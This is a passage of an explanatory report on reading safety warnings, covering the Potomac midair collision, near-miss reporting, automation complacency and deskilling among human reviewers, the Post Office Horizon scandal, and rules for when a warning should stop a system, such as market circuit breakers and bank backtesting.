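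The programme can also assess a fault only after somebody finds it. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list is from 2002 at Davis-Besse, the plant where a stuck valve had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. Leaking nozzles had let corrosion eat deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. After workers discovered the damage, the NRC estimated that this and other faults had increased the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

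### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

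The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The plane's approach to runway 33 crossed that route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach, and the gap was smaller farther from the bank. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the plane and would keep clear of it by eye, but the NTSB found that they had not positively identified it.

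Investigators then searched the existing records for close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | Who could see it | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Airlines, FAA | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 |
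| ASRS reports | Public | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend | Airlines | 2021–2024 | 78 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 |

The FAA and industry pooled most of these records, but not the Army's, in a data-sharing programme. The rows overlap because one encounter could produce several reports and a radar record. Many of the 15,214 encounters were within the rules, since pilots who could see each other were allowed to fly closer together. But the 85 closest radar encounters were about one in every 11,000 commercial flights, or roughly one every two weeks.

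These encounters were hard to notice by reading reports one at a time. The 90 mandatory reports were about one in 1,900 of the 172,518 that controllers had filed about the area's airspace. A search by place and type of aircraft would have found them, and investigators ran such a search after the crash.

One common indicator even made Reagan National look safer than average. When two aircraft get dangerously close, the collision-avoidance system can instruct the pilot to climb or descend. Planes near the airport received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But to avoid nuisance alarms, the system doesn't give these instructions to descending planes below 900 feet, so the indicator left out the part of the approach where the collision happened. The system does give milder traffic warnings at lower altitudes, but about half the commercial planes using the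 airport were not set up to record them for later analysis.

### Why nobody moved the route

Controllers at the airport had identified the danger without these statistics. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". Investigators found no written record of the proposal or the reply.

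The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the collision eventually happened, to make pilots more careful. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023 and turned it down because it defines hotspots as places on the ground. The office was right about the term, but turning down the request did nothing to reduce the danger to aircraft.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data but did not routinely combine them to find places where planes and helicopters repeatedly came close to each other. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations, which was a poor test of risk because an encounter could be dangerous without breaking a rule. They did not class any of the encounters as a near midair collision. The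 FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter charts every year, but it could not show that it had reviewed this one.

Other organisations had less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the flight, studied its pilots' reports and cockpit alerts but had no access to the FAA's radar data. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Radar records show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter pilots often did not know that they had set off an alert in an airliner, because their own aircraft lacked the alert system. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had contributed to these alerts.

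Tower staff had grown used to "making it work" with heavy traffic and relied on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by eye. The NTSB describes this as a gradual normalisation, much like the one Vaughan found at NASA.

Some of this may be hindsight, because investigators knew which airport to examine, and other airports may have similar records and no collision. Perrow made the same objection about the memos that preceded Three Mile Island. It is less convincing here, because controllers had named the place more than eleven years before the crash and their proposals were modest. Marking a chart takes little work, so even a small chance of a collision would have justified it. After the crash, the FAA took about six weeks to remove that stretch of Route 4 from its charts.

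### More danger or more candour

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Reports may rise because there is more danger or because staff have become more willing to speak up, and a fall is just as ambiguous.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a voluntary reporting programme for charter operators. Its members filed 210 reports in January 2025 but 146 in June. The foundation suggests that seasonal traffic, better training and safer flying may explain the decline, but also that fewer people may be reporting. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation again treats lower numbers as encouraging but promises to watch for "reporting fatigue".

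A second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report can help separate these explanations. At Reagan National, airline programmes received about 18 pilot reports a year of close calls with helicopters. Radar data show about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on two of the helicopter routes. The two measures don't cover exactly the same events, but a change in their ratio could still be informative. If reports doubled while radar encounters stayed level, pilots would probably have become more candid. A doubling of radar encounters with no rise in reports would show that the danger had grown unreported.

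A complete lack of reports should also raise questions. Military helicopters made 10,990 flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to January 2025. The safety manager of the Army brigade involved said that its pilots had filed no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the accident. The pilots told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, so fear is an unlikely explanation. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that pilots don't file reports because filing takes effort and they doubt that anything will change.

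### Heinrich's ratio

Many safety programmes justify collecting near-miss reports with a ratio proposed by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and conclude that removing the small events at the bottom will prevent the disaster at the top.

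The safety engineer Fred Manuele and other critics object that nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original files no longer exist. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from American companies and arrived at a different ratio, with one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. The radar records from Reagan National contain 15,214 close encounters under one definition and 85 under another.

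A bigger problem is that small and large accidents often have different causes. Preventing cuts and falls at a refinery does little to prevent an explosion. Before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. The nuclear figures also support this, since two of 74 precursors accounted for most of the risk.

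People can reject the fixed ratio and still value near misses that share a cause with accidents. Minor injuries at a refinery usually have different causes from major accidents. But when a plane passes just above a helicopter on Route 4, the same route, runway and reliance on eyesight could lead to a collision if the height or timing were slightly different.

### When a near miss reassures people

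Even a relevant near miss can make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. The manager had made the same decisions in all three cases. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on when a storm might damage it. Those who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to take the risk.

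A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, so it isn't always a mistake to feel reassured. But it is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Take the 85 closest radar encounters at Reagan National, none of which ended in a collision. If each had carried a probability p of collision, the chance of escaping all 85 would be

(1 − p)^85.

Three years without a collision could not show whether the route was safe enough. Even if each encounter had about a 3.5% risk of collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collision in that time. With about 26 such encounters a year, that risk would mean nearly one collision a year, which the airport's longer history rules out. That history doesn't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would produce a collision about every 38 years. The crash came 39 years after the first edition of the helicopter chart.

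Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, suggests a remedy. People became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was described as one that had been avoided. Both descriptions fit Duane Arnold, where the backup systems worked and the core had a 1 in 1,250 chance of damage. The NRC's method requires staff to estimate how close each event came to disaster. The FAA had no comparable estimate for the encounters over the Potomac.

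### What reports add to other data

Supporters of near-miss reporting argue that it reveals risks before an accident does. In a flyer from GAJSC (2025), a government and industry safety group, a former head of US air traffic services wrote that controllers and technicians who could admit honest mistakes without fear helped managers find and reduce risks. The former official had run such a system but gave no measurement of how many accidents it prevented, which would be hard to measure.

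The reports from Reagan National are better evidence. Investigators read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 individually. More than one described helicopters above their permitted altitude, missing or unclear radio messages, trouble on the approach to runway 33, or a single controller handling both planes and helicopters. All of these contributed to the collision. Radar could show how often aircraft came close to each other, but not that a controller was overloaded or a message was garbled.

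Reporting therefore worked largely as its defenders promise, and the failure came afterwards. That failure can also discourage further reports, since controllers who get no answer to a proposal have less reason to make another. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define "close encounter" objectively, publish a database of close encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in each one while the data still exist.

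## When human overseers stop catching errors

Controllers at Reagan National noticed the danger, but nobody with the power to move the route did so. In many workplaces the trouble starts earlier, when the people who are supposed to check a machine gradually stop finding its mistakes. The machine may then look as good as ever, or even better, because people correct it less often.

People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. They also lose skills they no longer practise. After many false alarms, they may stop responding to real ones, which is called alarm fatigue. Sometimes people notice errors and complain, but the organisation explains the complaints away. Managers can look for these problems in ordinary records or with simple tests, although every sign has a weakness.

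| Sign | Possible problem | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override the machine less often | Complacency | The machine may have improved |
| Reviewers spend less time on each case | Complacency | Practice also makes people faster |
| Reviewers catch fewer deliberately planted errors | Complacency or lost skill | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| People do worse with the machine switched off | Lost skill | The cases or the workload may have changed |
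| Staff act on fewer alarms, or more slowly | Alarm fatigue | Most of the alarms they ignore may be false |
| Complaints and successful appeals increase | Errors that reviewers miss | People may have no way to complain or to prove their case |

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges, and they must step in when the system misses a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also found that people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine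 gave no warning, and that training and instructions did not prevent this.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where the machine fails far more often than a good one would in real use, so real reviewers may have even less reason to keep looking. A missed fault doesn't prove that someone was careless, since anyone with several tasks has to look away from each of them sometimes.

One remedy with some experimental support is to hand the task back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. These periods of manual work would also let managers regularly see how well people perform by themselves.

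Alarm fatigue develops because most alarms are false when failures are rare. In the first worked example, staff received about 55 false alarms for every true one. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices need no action from staff. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents in three and a half years, and 80 of them ended in a death. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors can also find it exhausting when software keeps marking harmless spots as possible growths.

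Staff who ignore 95% of alarms may be tired, or they may be correctly ignoring false ones. To find out, a manager can compare how often they respond to true alarms and to false ones. Staff who respond to 60% of true alarms and 5% of false ones are still using their judgement. If they respond to 5% of both, they are probably no longer looking at the alarms. When true alarms are too rare for this comparison, the manager needs to test staff with drills.

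### Two explanations for fewer overrides

US bank supervisors wrote in 2011 that frequent overrides were often a sign that a model needed revision. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, both when reviewers check loan decisions and when they approve an AI agent's actions.

Suppose an insurer uses software to decide 1,000 claims a month and a reviewer checks every decision. The software gets 50 claims wrong. The reviewer catches 40 of these errors and never overrides a correct decision. A year later, the reviewer overrides 20 decisions a month. The software may now make half as many errors, or the reviewer may be half as likely to notice one.

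| | First year | Better software | Less attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors per month | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Overrides | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The override rate is 2% in both cases, but six times as many errors get through when the reviewer is the cause. A manager who sees only the override rate might take it as good news and give the reviewer more claims to check.

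The last row separates the two explanations. Each month the insurer secretly adds 50 claims with decisions it knows are wrong. If the reviewer approves one, the insurer cancels it before paying. An attentive reviewer still catches about 40. If the reviewer catches only about 20, overrides fell at least partly because the reviewer was missing more errors.

Planted errors also give an estimate of how often the software is wrong:

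software errors ≈ correct overrides / share of planted errors caught.

With 20 overrides and a catch rate of 40%, the estimate is 20/0.4 = 50 errors. With a catch rate of 80%, it is 25. The insurer can therefore estimate how many errors nobody found, which it could not do from the overrides alone.

The test needs more than ten planted errors a month. With only ten, a reviewer who catches 80% on average would catch six or fewer in about 12% of months, and one who catches 40% would catch seven or more in about 5% of months. The insurer should also include some decisions it knows are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

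Time per review is easier to collect, and a reviewer who approves complicated claims in four seconds is not reading them. Smaller changes in review time are harder to interpret. In the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors tended to spend longer inspecting the bowel with AI assistance, but only the less experienced ones found more growths. Time on a task is a poor measure of attention unless someone also checks the results.

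### Planted threats at airport security

Airports have used planted errors for many years, because real bombs and guns are too rare to show whether security staff would notice them. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the weapon was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

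In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these planted images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. The software had added a weapon to 2.9% of bags. The researchers randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other. They needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and 30% from chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

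The researchers then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. Those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, so the scores were useful. But screeners caught a larger share of planted weapons than of real ones. Some planted images look artificial, and in an earlier study at an international airport, screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic.

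A similar gap would mislead the insurer. If its reviewer caught 60% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the formula would give 33 software errors a month when there were 50. Before relying on the estimate, the insurer should thoroughly check a random sample of approved claims, as the airport did with its covert tests.

The airport's average score rose over the four years, to around 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, so screeners had plenty of time to memorise the rest. The researchers also had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners often reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

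Planting errors changes people's behaviour as well as measuring it. People are worse at finding things they rarely see, so regularly showing screeners planted images of weapons helps keep them alert. This is good for security, but the scores don't show how the screeners would perform without the planted images. If an insurer tested its reviewers this way for only one month a year, the results could overstate how well they perform in the other eleven.

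The results can still help managers plan shifts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster the longer they continued.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

Doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the share of exams in which a doctor finds at least one, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Adenomas are common, so hospitals can measure detection without planting test cases.

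*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

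The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), which remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, about as often as before.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They call this deskilling. To rule out other changes over time, however, they argue that doctors this experienced would hardly change in skill within a few months, which also makes a true loss of skill less likely. A change in attention fits the short period better and might also be easier to reverse.

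The detection rate could also have fallen for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as different patients or doctors having less time for each. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room to treat more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection on days with AI as well as days without it. The rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

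They also acknowledge that some of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

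The later trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such effect. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) five millimetres or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
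| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors performed no better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage.

This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and any earlier dip in performance may have disappeared by then. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their results are also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%.

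The two studies give some reason to suspect that unaided performance drops during periods when people use AI, but little reason to think the loss is permanent. A comparison with similar Polish centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension of screening, which would have affected those centres too.

The Polish result also gives reason to doubt the remedy from the simulator experiments, because the doctors already worked without AI on some days and their unaided detection rate still fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

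### Complaints about the Horizon system

In Britain's Post Office scandal, people noticed the machine's errors and reported them for years. The Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in September 1999. Horizon sometimes showed money as missing when it wasn't. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. About 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

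Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false shortfalls. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it was installed, and their complaints grew louder over the years. Members of Parliament took up their cases, and in 2009 the sub-postmasters formed a campaign group. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce false shortfalls. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

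Horizon had no option for disputing a figure, according to *Post Office Horizon cases*, a page from the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. Sub-postmasters had to accept the figure before they could start the next trading period. Anyone who later searched Horizon for disputed balances would have found none, much as the Army had no hazard reports from its helicopter pilots.

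The Post Office did have records of convictions. The Post Office's *POL FOIA response to Mr Nick Wallis* (2020), a reply to a journalist, gives these numbers for prosecutions that it had brought:

| Year | Convictions |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 6 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 1998 | 20 |
| 1999 | 50 |
| 2000 | 57 |
| 2001 | 78 |
| 2002 | 56 |

Computer Weekly puts the average number of Post Office prosecutions before the Horizon IT system at six a year. From 2000 to 2002, the average was about 64 a year. *Post Office scandal prosecutions data should have been a red flag*, published in Significance, argues that these numbers should have alerted people to the problem.

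The increase is evidence, though less clear than it looks. In his *Second Witness Statement* to the inquiry, the Post Office executive Simon Recaldin noted that convictions began to rise shortly before Horizon arrived. He also said that the numbers before and after the end of 1999 are not directly comparable, and that the 2020 data contained some errors. The Post Office had another 104 convictions with no recorded date. Even if all 104 dated from 1991 to 1998, the average for that period would be only 19 a year, less than a third of the later figure. Lost records could narrow the gap further.

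A real increase in convictions could also have had causes other than faults in Horizon. Better accounting software would uncover more theft, and a legal change in 1999 made it easier to use computer evidence in court. The number of convictions was therefore as ambiguous as an override rate. It was a strong reason to test Horizon, but it could not by itself show that Horizon was wrong.

Several inexpensive checks could have helped. The Post Office could have kept separate paper accounts at a sample of branches, or entered made-up transactions whose correct totals it already knew. It could also have counted unexplained surpluses. The inquiry found that Horizon's errors created false gains as well as false losses, and theft doesn't explain a surplus. Ordinary mistakes at the counter can also cause surpluses, so the Post Office would have needed to compare the number with figures from before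 Horizon.

A yearly review that started after Horizon's launch could easily have missed the increase. In Scotland, where public prosecutors handled the cases, Significance reports 11, 10, 15, 8 and 9 convictions in successive three-year periods from 2000 to 2014. These numbers are fairly steady, so they would soon have looked normal. To detect a fault present from the start, someone has to compare the figures with those from before the system arrived.

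Court results gave false reassurance too. The inquiry estimates that only about 7.5% of the people prosecuted were acquitted. The courts were relying on Horizon's own data, much as JPMorgan's backtests had relied on the traders' own valuations, so the low acquittal rate did not independently confirm that the shortfalls were real. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office had supported a legal presumption that computers work properly, and that sub-postmasters were held responsible for losses unless they could prove otherwise. To do that, they needed information about the software that they could not get.

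Successful appeals came too late to be a useful warning. About 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. Courts quashed the first convictions in December 2020, more than twenty years after Horizon's launch. A low rate of successful appeals does little to show that a system is reliable if people cannot see the evidence against them.

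Each accusation could seem plausible by itself, since some people who handle cash do steal. The pattern was easier to see by comparing many branches, but the Post Office dealt with sub-postmasters one at a time while insisting that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office was also the alleged victim, the investigator and, in England and Wales, usually the prosecutor. Nobody independent was responsible for counting how many unconnected people had reported the same problem.

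The inquiry has not yet set out in detail who saw which figures and when. In July, its chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the five remaining volumes were still some months from publication.

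## Deciding when a warning should stop the system

At Reagan National, JPMorgan and the Post Office, warnings reached people who could have acted on them. They had to weigh a warning that might be wrong against the disruption that acting would certainly cause, usually under pressure to carry on. An organisation can do much of this weighing beforehand by working out how likely a failure must be to justify stopping the system.

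### The cost rule

Suppose a company uses software to send payments. Let p be the probability of a serious failure, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of the stop. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × L × s > C.

If a one-hour pause costs $10,000 and would avert half of a $50 million loss, the company should pause whenever the probability that the alarm is right is above 10,000/25,000,000, or 0.04%. The alarm in the first worked example was right only 1.8% of the time, but that is more than 40 times the threshold, so it would still justify a pause.

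Even without an indicator, the 0.1% weekly chance of failure in that example would be high enough to justify a pause every week. With the indicator, the chance falls to about 0.01% in a week without an alarm, so the company can skip the pause in about 95% of weeks. Pausing every week would avert an expected $25,000 a week at a cost of $10,000, while pausing only after an alarm would avert $22,500 at a cost of about $500.

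The indicator affects the decision only if a pause costs between about $2,600 and $440,000. Below that range, the company should pause every week even without an alarm, and above it, the company should carry on even after one.

High costs can therefore make a fairly good alarm useless. The costs also fall on different people. If customers would bear four-fifths of the $50 million loss, a company that counted only its own share would wait to stop the system until the probability of the loss reached 0.2%, five times the proper threshold.

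False alarms also cost money by making staff more likely to ignore the next alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to respond during the following year. The company can expect about 0.047 true alarms in that year, and responding to each would save $25 million. The one-point drop therefore costs about $12,000, which is more than the pause itself costs.

The rule also assumes that the stop does no harm and that nobody changes their behaviour because they expect a stop. In stock markets, people have changed their behaviour because they expected trading to stop.

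### Market circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading once an index has fallen by a set amount in a day. Because it responds to a fall that has already happened, it needs no forecast, but it can limit only later losses.

US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, describes the exchanges' repeated changes to the trigger since then. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was about 12% at the time. The exchanges later raised the trigger to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster. When the breaker first halted trading, in October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. The original 250 points would by then have been a fall of about 3%. A threshold in fixed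 units can therefore become far too sensitive if nobody updates it.

The exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10%. The Dow fell about 9% in the 2010 flash crash, which was too little to trigger a halt. Under the current rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, halts for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and closes for the day if it falls 20%. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

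Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it mathematically. In the model, nobody can adjust their holdings during a halt, so owning shares becomes riskier as a halt approaches. Some investors sell, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers.

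The researchers also studied trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. They found that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a trigger, and that falls became more likely, according to Vereckey's MIT article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the model, but a market that has dropped 6% in a day would probably be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

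The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% triggers. The S&P 500 fell at most 6.07% on 11 March 2020, and at most 12.18% on 16 March after trading resumed. This is reasonable evidence against a strong effect, but the exchanges were reviewing their own rule. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market's opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to sell ahead of them.

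Other research on the March 2020 halts is also fairly favourable. WFE, an industry group for exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

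### China's four-day experiment

China provides a better test because researchers can compare its market with and without a circuit breaker. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index hit 7% at 1:33. On 7 January it hit 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, after about one more minute of trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

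Jian and colleagues compared these four days with a period when China had no circuit breaker but the index moved far enough to have triggered one. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a trigger, which did not happen in the comparison period. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the trigger, while the supply of orders to meet it barely changed. But they found no change in ordinary volatility or in how often prices fell, whereas Chen and colleagues found rising volatility in the United States.

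Four days are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the falling market was not the only cause. China's design probably strengthened the effect. The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, traders knew that another small fall would keep them from selling until the next day. The 5% trigger was also tight for a market that had lost 45% in three months the previous summer. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the US study, told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds.

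A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the stock market slump, but its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to argue that a halt triggered by volatility would have weaker side effects than one triggered by price.

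### Capital charges that rise with each exception

Bank supervisors respond more gradually to backtesting exceptions. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a multiplier used to set a bank's capital stays at 1.50 for up to four exceptions in 250 trading days. It rises to 1.70 at five (about 13% above 1.50) and reaches 2.00 at ten (about 33% above), when supervisors may also ban the model. The 1996 rules raised the multiplier by the same proportions.

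Supervisors can act on as few as five exceptions because their first response is only a modest increase in required capital. Sound models sometimes have five exceptions too, so banning a model on that evidence would be excessive.

The rules also require an individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level to fall back on the supervisors' standard method for calculating its capital. The bank can then keep trading without relying on the suspect model.

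In March 2020 the capital rule threatened to do harm, because higher capital requirements can push banks to cut back their trading just when markets most need buyers. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, found that nine of the largest US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter. The automatic response would have raised capital requirements across the banking system by $3.3 billion. US regulators first froze the multipliers and later excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) also gave British banks temporary relief.

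To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran six simpler ones on a mixture of shares and bonds. The best had six exceptions, about as many as the banks, and the worst had 11. The researchers concluded that the unusual market was the main cause of the exceptions. Their evidence supports the regulators' decision, but it doesn't rule out faults in some banks' models. The worst of the six simpler models used week-old data and outdated settings, so slow updates could have added to the exceptions at some banks.

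### Smaller steps before a full stop

The payment company could also prepare several responses of increasing severity. In this invented example, the last column gives the probability of failure above which each response is better than the one before it.

| Response | Cost | Share of the $50 million loss averted | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay large payments | $2,000 | 20% | 0.02% |
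| Pause for an hour | $10,000 | 50% | 0.05% |
| Return to the previous version, with lower payment limits | $100,000 | 70% | 0.9% |
| Shut down for a week | $1 million | 90% | 9% |

The threshold for each step is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it would avert in a failure. Returning to the previous version instead of pausing costs another $90,000 and would avert another $10 million in losses, so it is justified when the probability of failure is above 0.9%. In a week without an alarm, that probability is about 0.01%, and the company carries on. One alarm raises it to 1.8%, which is enough to justify returning to the previous version. Two independent alarms raise it to about 24%, which is enough to justify a shutdown.

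If a shutdown were the only option, the company should ignore a single alarm, because a shutdown is justified only when the probability of failure is above 2.2%. The company could improve the indicator until its alarms justified a shutdown, or it could build a cheaper response. Cutting the cost of a stop to a tenth has the same effect on the decision rule as making an alarm ten times as likely to be right. Engineers may well find it easier to build a pause button than to predict a rare failure ten times as accurately.

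Whether the company can undo the response also matters. After an hour's pause, staff can restart the software if they find nothing wrong, so a false alarm does limited harm. They can also use the hour to investigate before deciding on anything more drastic. A brief, reversible step lets them act early on weak evidence. If they wait for certainty, they use up the lead time, and a stop prevents less of the loss.

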